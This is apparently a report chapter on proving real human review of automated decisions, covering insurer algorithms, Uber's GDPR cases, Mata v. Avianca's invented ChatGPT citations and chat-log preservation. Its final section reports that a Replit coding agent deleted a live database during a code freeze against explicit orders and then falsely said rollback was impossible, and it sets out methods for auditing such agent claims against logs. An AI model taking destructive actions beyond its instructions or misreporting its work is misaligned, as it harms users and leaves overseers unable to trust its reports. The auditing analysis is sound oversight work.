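UnitedHealth faces a similar suit over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and wrongly deny post-hospital care to members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans. As in the Cigna case, much depends on what the insurer promised. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the court allowed the plaintiffs to demand internal records because the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions.

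The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth must disclose who developed the algorithm, how it works, what the developers wanted to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. In May the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the records. In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence. The court has not decided whether the denials were wrong.

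The two cases may produce different kinds of evidence. ProPublica obtained figures on how fast Cigna's doctors worked, while the Minnesota order is mainly about design. A memo stating that staff should follow nH Predict would be strong evidence against UnitedHealth, even if each reviewer had spent an hour on the file, but it would not show whether a particular reviewer would have refused the care anyway.

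### What SB 1120 requires of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when health insurers use AI, an algorithm or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That decision must be made by a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, who must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances.

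The older California law that Drozd applied already reserved the decision for such a professional. SB 1120 also specifies what the professional must consider, which makes a batch signature much harder to defend. It covers ordinary software too, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its tool is not AI. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to log what the reviewer opened. A regulator who suspects that a review was a formality, which is also an issue under European law, still has to prove it from whatever records the insurer keeps.

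### Measurements that would strengthen the timing evidence

Cigna already counted each doctor's PxDx cases every month, so it could presumably have collected better evidence about the reviews, most directly a log of which files the doctors opened. With that log, investigators could check whether doctors opened almost none of the files, instead of inferring it from the time spent on each review. Investigators would also have to find out whether the PxDx screen gave doctors access to the files.

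The override rate is the share of proposed denials that the doctors rejected. The rate alone doesn't show how many wrong denials the doctors missed. Suppose doctors reject 2 of 1,000 proposed denials, and independent reviewers then examine all 1,000 with the full medical records. If the reviewers find that Cigna should have paid only those two claims, the doctors caught every wrong denial. If the reviewers find 50 claims that Cigna should have paid, including those two, the doctors missed 48.

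Successful appeals are a poor substitute for such a re-examination. In 2023 a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna how many claims each medical director had refused through PxDx, and how often patients appealed and won. Its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, noted that Cigna's Medicare Advantage members appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate probably exaggerates how often Cigna was wrong. The number of successful appeals can also be far lower than the number of errors. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and many of the others may have paid a bill they did not owe.

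Cigna could test its own account of the reviews by planting errors, as in the reliance drills described earlier. It could take claims whose diagnoses are on the approved list, have the software mark them as mismatches, and add them to the batches. A doctor who compares the codes with the policy, as Cigna says its doctors did, should reject most of those denials. If she signs them all, she is not making even that comparison, however long she spends on each batch.

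## Uber's dismissed drivers and the legal test for real human review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, a similar ride-hailing company. One concerned four drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had investigated every case, but it convinced the court of this for only one driver. It lost on the other three because it could not show that its staff's review was more than a formality. In California, by contrast, a regulator who suspects that an insurer's doctors sign denials as a formality has to prove it.

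### Article 22 of the GDPR

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the organisation must usually let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

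The word "solely" lets an organisation avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to add someone who changes nothing. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Amsterdam judgments, explains that the European data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, do not allow this involvement to be symbolic. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. A court cannot tell from a job title or a workflow chart whether she meets these conditions, so it has to find out what she did.

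### Uber's description of its reviews

Uber told each of the four drivers that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the third driver's message gave details of the alleged conduct.

In court, Uber described a procedure in several steps. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, and WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the earlier judgment in the same dispute, set it out as follows:

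1. Software applies dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud.
2. Employees of Uber's risk team investigate the case. Internal protocols require them to examine other facts besides the software's information.
3. Two employees decide, and Uber dismisses the driver only if both agree.

On paper, this is a much better review than Cigna's, where former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. But Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about these drivers. According to TaxiPoint, a trade publication, the court noted that the employees worked remotely in Kraków and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the first, second or fourth driver. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had temporarily blocked a driver and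 talked to them before making a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that its employees' part was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The third driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the dismissal, and because nobody disputed this, the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview can also be a formality if the interviewer has already decided or cannot stop the dismissal. But this driver had taken part in the interview and could have contradicted Uber's account of it, whereas none of the drivers could know what had happened in Kraków.

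The court found only that Uber had failed to show that its human review was more than symbolic. The drivers' union, ADCU, overstates this in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, which says the court found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act". Uber's employees may have studied every trip, or they may have approved whatever the software flagged. The judges also did not have to settle whether the software's suspicions were correct, because the case was about the drivers' rights to information. An investigator therefore could not use the judgment to tell whether employees had followed the software blindly or been misled by its output.

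### The burden of proof

Dutch judges had ruled on Uber's fraud dismissals twice before, with opposite results. In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had dismissed another group of drivers by solely automated decisions, according to Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog. Uber had not appeared in court, and IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports its complaint that the default judgment was "automatic and not considered". In March 2021 the same court heard Uber's side in the case of the four drivers and did not accept that Uber had acted without human input, according to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*.

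The appeal judges reached a different result about much the same procedure, mainly because they expected Uber to explain more. Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on a fact must normally prove it. The drivers claimed that no person had meaningfully reviewed their cases, but they could hardly prove this when Uber held the records. After the 2021 judgments, the organisations backing the drivers complained that the court had put an undue burden of proof on workers. The appeal judges required Uber to explain what its employees had contributed, and accepted the drivers' claim when Uber did not.

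Slides on data protection cases (Zwenneblog, 2023) raise the question of whether the court partly reversed the burden of proof. Strictly speaking, it may not have, though the result for Uber was the same either way. Dutch courts can require a party to answer a claim in more detail when that party holds the relevant facts, and they can treat the claim as established if the answer lacks enough detail. The GDPR also makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they process personal data lawfully.

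The burden of proof matters most when the record is poor. Zhao and colleagues' auditors could return a verdict of "undecidable" when the approval log was missing, but a court has to decide for one side. If the drivers must prove that nobody reviewed their cases properly, a missing record protects Uber, which then has little reason to keep one. If Uber must explain the review, it can lose the case because of the same gap. A rule that put the burden on claimants worked against three of the patients who sued Cigna, because they had no evidence against the company's assurance that PxDx had not handled their claims.

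Making the company explain also has a drawback, because a company that reviewed its cases carefully but kept poor notes will lose, while one that filled in every form without proper review may win. Still, only the company could have kept better records, so it is fairer for the company to bear that risk than for the drivers to. Uber may have had better evidence and withheld it, since it argued that details of its fraud detection were trade secrets, but a company can't expect a court to give it credit for reviewers' work that it keeps secret.

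### When a real review removes the right to an explanation

The finding on human involvement also determined what the drivers could learn about the software. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The court ordered Uber to disclose, at an aggregate level, the factors it had considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had been dismissed. Uber could not refuse to disclose everything on the grounds of trade secrecy.

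But the court limited this right to decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

The court's reading could make a joint decision harder to investigate when software has misled a careful reviewer. Suppose an Uber employee studies a case carefully but relies on a misleading fraud report that she cannot check, like the claims reviewer in version B. Her involvement could be real enough to take the decision outside Article 22, and the driver would then lose the right to learn how the software had produced the report. The driver would have kept that right if nobody had reviewed the report.

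### The penalty of 2023 and the fine of 2026

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the required information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000, growing by €4,000 a day. According to ADCU, Uber had supplied only more information about the human review and argued again that the dismissals were not automated. It was too late to use that evidence because the appeal court had already decided that question, and the drivers were now entitled to an explanation of the automated part.

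A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine covers different decisions from those in the 2023 judgment. The French regulator CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions, so it did not have to judge whether a review was good enough.

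Uber disputes part of this. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. With so few drivers involved, good records could settle the dispute case by case, by showing who made each decision, when, and what that person had looked at. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling.

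In a separate class action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber's software also allocates rides and sets drivers' pay without human involvement. Article 22 may change before these cases end. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it into a list of conditions under which organisations may use automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

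### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Uber both ran the software and employed the reviewers, but in many other cases one company supplies a score and another decides what to do with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

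The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency, having decided nothing, would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender usually does not know how the agency calculated it. A provider's score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if someone at its customer makes the final decision. The Amsterdam court had already moved in this direction. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) includes fraud probability scores among the processes that court treated as automated decisions.

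Investigators can test for strong reliance without knowing what happened in any single review. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan if the score is too low. That alone doesn't prove that the score decides, because people with low scores often have other problems that would worry a bank. A better test compares applicants just below the bank's threshold with those just above it, who should be nearly identical in other respects. If the bank lends to 10 of 1,000 applicants just below the threshold and 700 of 1,000 just above it, the score is almost certainly the cause. The Court of Justice did not specify how large the difference in lending rates must be.

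### Records that would prove a real review

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law. It drops the restriction on most solely automated decisions but keeps one for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must inform the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is automated processing used to evaluate a person. The government can make further rules on what counts as meaningful involvement.

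The European criteria are whether the reviewer has authority, is competent and considers all the relevant data. The British test adds how much the profile influenced the decision. Investigators need a different record to check each criterion.

Uber's rule that two employees had to agree gave each of them a veto on paper. The best evidence that they could really use it would be a list of drivers whom the software had flagged and the employees had cleared, with proof that those drivers could keep working. PPC Land reports that, under the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, reviewers should likewise overrule the software when warranted. If Uber's team had cleared 300 of 1,000 flagged drivers, its part in the decisions would not have been symbolic. If it had cleared none, the software might have been right every time, or the employees might have been afraid to disagree.

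Competence, which the EU's AI Act also requires of people who oversee high-risk systems, is harder to document. Training certificates show which courses a reviewer attended, but not whether she can recognise a false alarm. Her results in reliance drills that include cases of wrongly flagged drivers would be better evidence. She also needs to know roughly what triggers a flag so she can tell which facts would refute it.

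To prove that a reviewer considered all the relevant data, an organisation needs a log of what she could open and what she did open. The time she spent is supporting evidence, as in the Cigna case. But some of the relevant data may not be in any file. Uber's software flagged drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and the driver may be the only one who knows that a road was closed. The organisation should therefore keep its question to the driver and the driver's answer. The driver will also have a copy of both. BHRRC's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* reports that Australia's workplace tribunal, applying a different law, ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider because employees had focused on his customer rating and not considered his view.

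It is easiest to judge how much the profile influenced a reviewer if she records her own judgement before she sees the score. If that is too expensive, she can write down her reasons when she decides, including the facts she relied on besides the score. Investigators should read many of these entries together. One note that a driver took "repeated suspicious detours" may reflect careful work, but if the same words appear under 200 dismissals, the employees probably copied them from the software.

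## Mata v. Avianca: chat transcripts as evidence

Uber could not show the Amsterdam court what its reviewers had done with the software's output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in Manhattan, a lawyer gave the judge his conversation with ChatGPT. A chat transcript records both the user's requests and the system's answers. This one established what ChatGPT had produced, but most of the evidence about the lawyers' conduct came from elsewhere.

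### The invented precedents

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Avianca had since gone through bankruptcy, and Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that this had paused the time limit.

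Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts how Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, researched that argument. Schwartz's firm worked mainly in New York's state courts, and its research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of "super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country, then stated the conclusion he wanted without citing any case. When he asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT invented them.

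The prompts show that Schwartz was looking for support for his argument rather than checking whether it was right. That is a risky way to research the law, but a request for supporting cases is still a request for real ones. One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a docket number, a citation and the names of three real judges. The clerk of the appeals court that supposedly decided it confirmed that it was not authentic. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The fake decision begins with a claim over one man's death and continues with a different man who could not board an overbooked flight.

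The output was therefore misleading, but a reasonable check would have exposed it, because Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. He looked for *Varghese* and could not find it, although he found two of ChatGPT's other cases in Fastcase. This corresponds to the finding in the insurance example that both the system and the reviewer failed.

### Two lawyers and four warnings

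Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers. Anyone who relied on the court's file would have thought LoDuca wrote them.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Schwartz | LoDuca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The firm files its argument with the invented cases | Wrote it from ChatGPT's excerpts | Checked the style and signed |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reply that they cannot find most of the cases | Read the reply and did not alert LoDuca | Forwarded it unread |
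| 11 and 12 April | The court orders copies of the decisions | Understood that the court could not find them | Left the search to Schwartz |
| 25 April | The firm files an affidavit with excerpts | Compiled it | Signed it under oath |
| 4 May | The court threatens LoDuca with sanctions | Realised, he said later, that he had made a serious error | Had to explain himself in writing |
| 25 May | The firm answers the court | Admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT | Said he had had no reason to doubt them |

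The affidavit of 25 April described its source only as an "online database". Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, identified the first five attachments as scanned ChatGPT screenshots because an arrow from the interface was still visible on the pages. LoDuca had also obtained extra time for the affidavit by telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Castel found that this lie had helped to conceal who was doing the work.

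### A question without a date

In his *Affidavit* of 25 May (Schwartz, 2023), Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content. He attached phone screenshots of a chat in which he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and available in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

The screenshots have no dates. The affidavit strongly suggested that Schwartz had asked the question before one of the two filings, and that the answers had misled him into making it. On 6 June he told the court instead that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real, and that the false answer had confirmed his suspicion.

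If Schwartz asked before 1 March, ChatGPT misled him twice, and he did make a check, though a poor one, because a system that has invented a case can just as easily confirm it. If he asked after 4 May, the answer cannot have contributed to either filing, because the court already had both. Castel did not decide which account was true, but he treated the contradiction between them as evidence of bad faith.

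It is also unclear when Schwartz searched for *Varghese*. His testimony could mean that he failed to find the case before the first filing or only before the second. This made little difference to the sanctions, since either way he knew he had not found the case before he made at least one of the filings. It matters more for understanding how he relied on ChatGPT in March, because ignoring a failed search is a different fault from not searching at all. His browser history or Fastcase's records might have settled the date, but a chat transcript could not, because he searched outside the chat.

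Schwartz later supplied a fuller history of his prompts and ChatGPT's answers, but he chose what to hand over while facing sanctions, and screenshots are easy to crop or edit. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, would have been a more independent source for the times of the messages.

The record also lacks the model's version. On 27 May Willison tried to get ChatGPT to expand the *Varghese* citation into a full account of the case. Some attempts produced a realistic fake, and others returned a message that ChatGPT could find no such case. He wondered whether the excerpts filed in April were a deliberate attempt to cover up an innocent first mistake, but noted that ChatGPT might have behaved differently a few months earlier.

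One screenshot includes ChatGPT's statement that it had found the case "upon double-checking". Willison objects that it had no way to double-check anything, and in any case a model's description of its own work is not a record of that work. Willison also notes that every page of the website carried a footer warning that ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information. An investigator should take the footer into account, but it does not make the output less misleading, because a warning that applies equally to every answer does not help the user identify a false one. In version A of the insurance case, by contrast, the reviewer could see from the note which letter the system had not processed.

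### Why the signature decided who answered

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign, file or later advocate a paper in court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The lawyers already had this duty to check when they used ChatGPT, so the court did not have to divide the blame between them and the chatbot.

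This is why LoDuca had to answer for a tool he had not used. According to Schwartz, LoDuca did not know how the research had been done. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, so his failure was not automation bias. But he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court, and he signed without reading any of the cited cases.

The warnings mattered so much because of the standard of proof. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that unreasonable conduct would have been enough. Castel raised the matter himself, so he had to find subjective bad faith. Careless research does not meet that standard, but conscious avoidance can, which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. After the letter from Avianca's lawyers, the court's orders and his own failed search, Schwartz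 could hardly claim it had not occurred to him that the cases might be fake.

Castel therefore based Schwartz's violation on the April affidavit, not on his research in February or March. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith on both occasions, because signing after no inquiry is worse than signing after a poor one. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the truth soon after the first warnings.

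Courts have good reasons to punish dishonesty more severely than mistakes, but a law firm that wants to prevent fake citations can learn more from the mistakes behind the 1 March filing. One lawyer did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases, and the other checked only his colleague's prose. OpenAI was not a party, and the sanctions did not depend on whether it should have designed ChatGPT differently.

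### Later cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most of the other American entries concern people who represented themselves. Charlotin counts decisions that discuss the problem, including some that ended with a warning, and does not try to track every fake citation. The number of filings with invented material must be higher, because some fakes escape notice.

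The database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Courts rarely need to know which tool was used, since the duty to check is the same for all of them, so their decisions are a poor source for finding out which products mislead lawyers most often. Even specialised legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering produced false material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

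Two recent cases from the same federal court as *Mata* show how judges work out who used a tool and who failed to check. In *Flycatcher*, a trademark dispute, the evidence came from the lawyer himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he testified under oath that he had found cases through an internet search, put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never personally checked the citations. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 did not exist. The judge held that submitting cases unread would have violated Rule 11 even if she believed the rest of his testimony. Because he kept filing false citations after her warnings, she entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

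Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a brief in the *LiveVideo* litigation that still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The line is strong evidence that somebody had pasted in a chatbot's answer, but it does not show who. The lawyer's typed signature did not show this either, because he had let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. In August 2025 the magistrate judge treated the line as further evidence that the lawyer had abandoned duties he could not delegate. A drafting history with a separate login for each person would have shown who pasted in the text, but the lawyer would still have had to answer for it.

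Candour still affects the penalty. A federal appeals court that imposed a $2,500 sanction on a lawyer in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming, according to Vaquill AI. One state has also changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library.

### How long a provider keeps a chat

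Schwartz still had his conversation and gave it to the court. If a user deletes a chat, investigators may have to rely on the provider's copy, which may not be kept for long. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. Under that policy, if Schwartz had deleted his chat on the day of the first filing, OpenAI's copy would have been gone by the end of March, before the court ordered him to produce anything.

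A copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers suspended this routine deletion for several months. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that the court was concerned about bias and representativeness. If people are more likely to delete certain kinds of chats, the remaining ones give a distorted picture of how they use ChatGPT.

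OpenAI called the order an overreach that broke its promises to users. As the defendant, it also had an interest in keeping possible evidence out of the case, but its users had no part in the dispute and had been relying on those promises. In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended the preservation duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and data from accounts the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). The company said it would not hand over the saved data to the Times or the court for the time being and would keep fighting such demands.

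The order never covered ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, or customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. Under such an agreement OpenAI does not log prompts or answers, so a deployer that chooses it for confidentiality will have no transcripts unless it keeps its own.

### Privilege in United States v. Heppner

Even a transcript that survives may be off limits to investigators if the law treats it as confidential. In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled on this question in a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, and believed he was the first American judge to do so (Rakoff, 2026). Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After Heppner learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his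 lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. He considered the purpose of the chats a closer question, but Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. The work product doctrine, which protects a lawyer's preparation for a case, did not cover the reports either, because Heppner had written them on his own initiative.

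The decision has limited reach. It does not bind other judges, and Rakoff openly disagreed with an earlier ruling from his own court on how far work product protection extends. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which it describes as protecting AI-assisted work product. Heppner was also a client acting alone. A lawyer in Schwartz's position would have a much stronger argument for withholding his research chats, because work product doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

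The ruling offers little reassurance to most other people whose decisions come under investigation. A claims reviewer who asks a public chatbot whether she made a mistake creates a document that her employer's opponents may be able to obtain. Rakoff also quotes a January 2026 ruling in the OpenAI litigation to support his view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform, which keeps them in the normal course of business. This seems too harsh, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and few expect those conversations to be disclosed in a stranger's lawsuit.

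The evidence investigators need depends on their question. The publishers wanted to know how ChatGPT behaves across many conversations, and a representative sample without names may be enough for that. An investigation of a single decision needs only one complete conversation, with its dates and the user's identity. A law firm can preserve this evidence by requiring staff to do client work in the firm's own account and storing each transcript in the case file, where the firm's duty of confidentiality also applies. Staff may switch to private accounts if they fear that every clumsy question will be used against them, so the firm should limit who can open the transcripts and for what purpose.

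## The Replit database deletion: an agent's account against its actions

In *Mata*, ChatGPT only wrote text, and the lawyers filed it themselves. An AI agent also acts, for instance by running commands on a computer, and it reports to the user what it has done. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then incorrectly told him that he could not get the data back.

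### What Lemkin and Replit reported

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in plain language and an AI system writes it. His app used a database of business contacts. The work took more than 100 hours over nine days, according to SaaStr, and Lemkin posted about it on X as he went.

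On 18 July Lemkin wrote that the agent had deleted the whole database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, did not work for databases, and that it had destroyed every version anyway. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates this post 19 July, but LatestLY's embedded copy is dated 18 July, probably because of time zones. The agent's false claim about rollback therefore seems to have misled him for less than a day.

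Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The early press reports relied mostly on Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, and several of the best-known details have only one source.

| Statement | Who vouched for it | What would test it |
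|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and Masad | The database's command log |
| It did so during a freeze, against explicit orders | Lemkin, with screenshots of the agent's admission | The full chat, matched with the times of the commands |
| It wiped the records of 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies | The agent, then SaaStr | A count of the restored records |
| A rollback was impossible | The agent; Lemkin later reported the opposite | The list of saved versions and a trial restore |
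| The agent had seen empty query results before the deletion | The agent, then SaaStr | The log of queries and results |
| It filled a database with 4,000 invented people | Lemkin | A saved copy of that database |

The Register described the screenshots only as what "appear to be" messages from Replit. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the figures for the size of the loss come from the agent's own admission, so repeating them in the press does not make them more reliable.

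It is also unclear what Lemkin's often-quoted eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them with the freeze. The Register quotes the number right after describing a video in which Lemkin discussed the invented people, so he may have been warning the agent about fake data. The complete chat would quickly settle this.

The accounts also disagree on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin, while Fast Company, as quoted in the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. If Lemkin needed Replit's engineers, the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, but closer to right about whether Lemkin could recover it himself. Lemkin's own post supports the simpler account, that the ordinary rollback worked.

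Lemkin could have doubted the agent sooner, because Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes, The Stack found. He had much less chance of preventing the deletion. He was the only person overseeing the agent, and his freeze was only an instruction in the chat, which did not restrict what the agent could do. SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and on 20 July Lemkin complained that the agent had broken another one within seconds. SaaStr also admits that nobody there had realised that the development version and the live app shared one database.

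### Checking the agent's claims

The central step in auditing an agent is to compare what it told the user with records of what it did:

1. The investigator lists the factual claims in the agent's messages, such as "all tests pass" or "the old versions are gone".
2. For each claim she looks for a record that the agent could not write or edit, such as the database server's log of commands.
3. She converts all times to the same time zone and marks each claim as confirmed, contradicted or untested.
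4. She then goes through the records for actions that the agent never mentioned.

Part of the transcript can serve as evidence in the second step. The software around a model usually stores each command the model requests and its result. These entries are more trustworthy than the model's prose, provided nobody has altered them. But a command can fail or have unexpected effects, so the database's log is better evidence of what happened to the data.

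Replit's agent also saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the whole project. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each one has a timestamp, an indication of what changed and an AI-written description of the work. The description is another claim by the agent and needs the same checking, though an investigator could easily mistake it for a log entry.

Restoring data can damage the evidence. The quick-start guide quoted by The Stack warned that a rollback discards later changes, including the context of the conversation with the AI. The rollback that saved Lemkin's contacts may have removed the agent's false statements from the project's history. Lemkin had screenshots, but an organisation should export the chat and the logs before anyone starts a restore.

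### False reports, mistaken beliefs and unsupported guesses

Once the investigator has found a false claim, she needs to know what kind of error it was, because the remedies differ.

- A *false report* contradicts information that the agent had. The test program returns three failures, for example, and the agent tells the user that everything passed.
- A *mistaken belief* rests on information that was wrong or out of date, such as an old help page.
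- An *unsupported guess* has nothing behind it either way.

To tell whether an agent's claim is a false report, an investigator needs everything the agent received before it made the claim, including its instructions, the documents it could open and the results of its commands. If the agent says it ran a test but the transcript contains no such command, that is also a false report, because the claim is about the agent's own actions.

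SaaStr writes that the agent "lied" when it claimed that rollbacks did not cover databases, but also complains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. If so, the claim was probably a guess rather than a lie, though it could also have been a mistaken belief. Replit (2025) announced previews of checkpoints and a "time travel" feature only two months before the incident, and a model trained on older material might have learned about a product without them. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options.

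The agent's claim to have destroyed every saved version is different, because it describes an action. The rollback worked, so at least one version survived. If the command log shows no attempt to delete the saved versions, the agent reported an action it never took. If the log shows a deletion command that returned a success message but left a copy elsewhere, the agent was mistaken.

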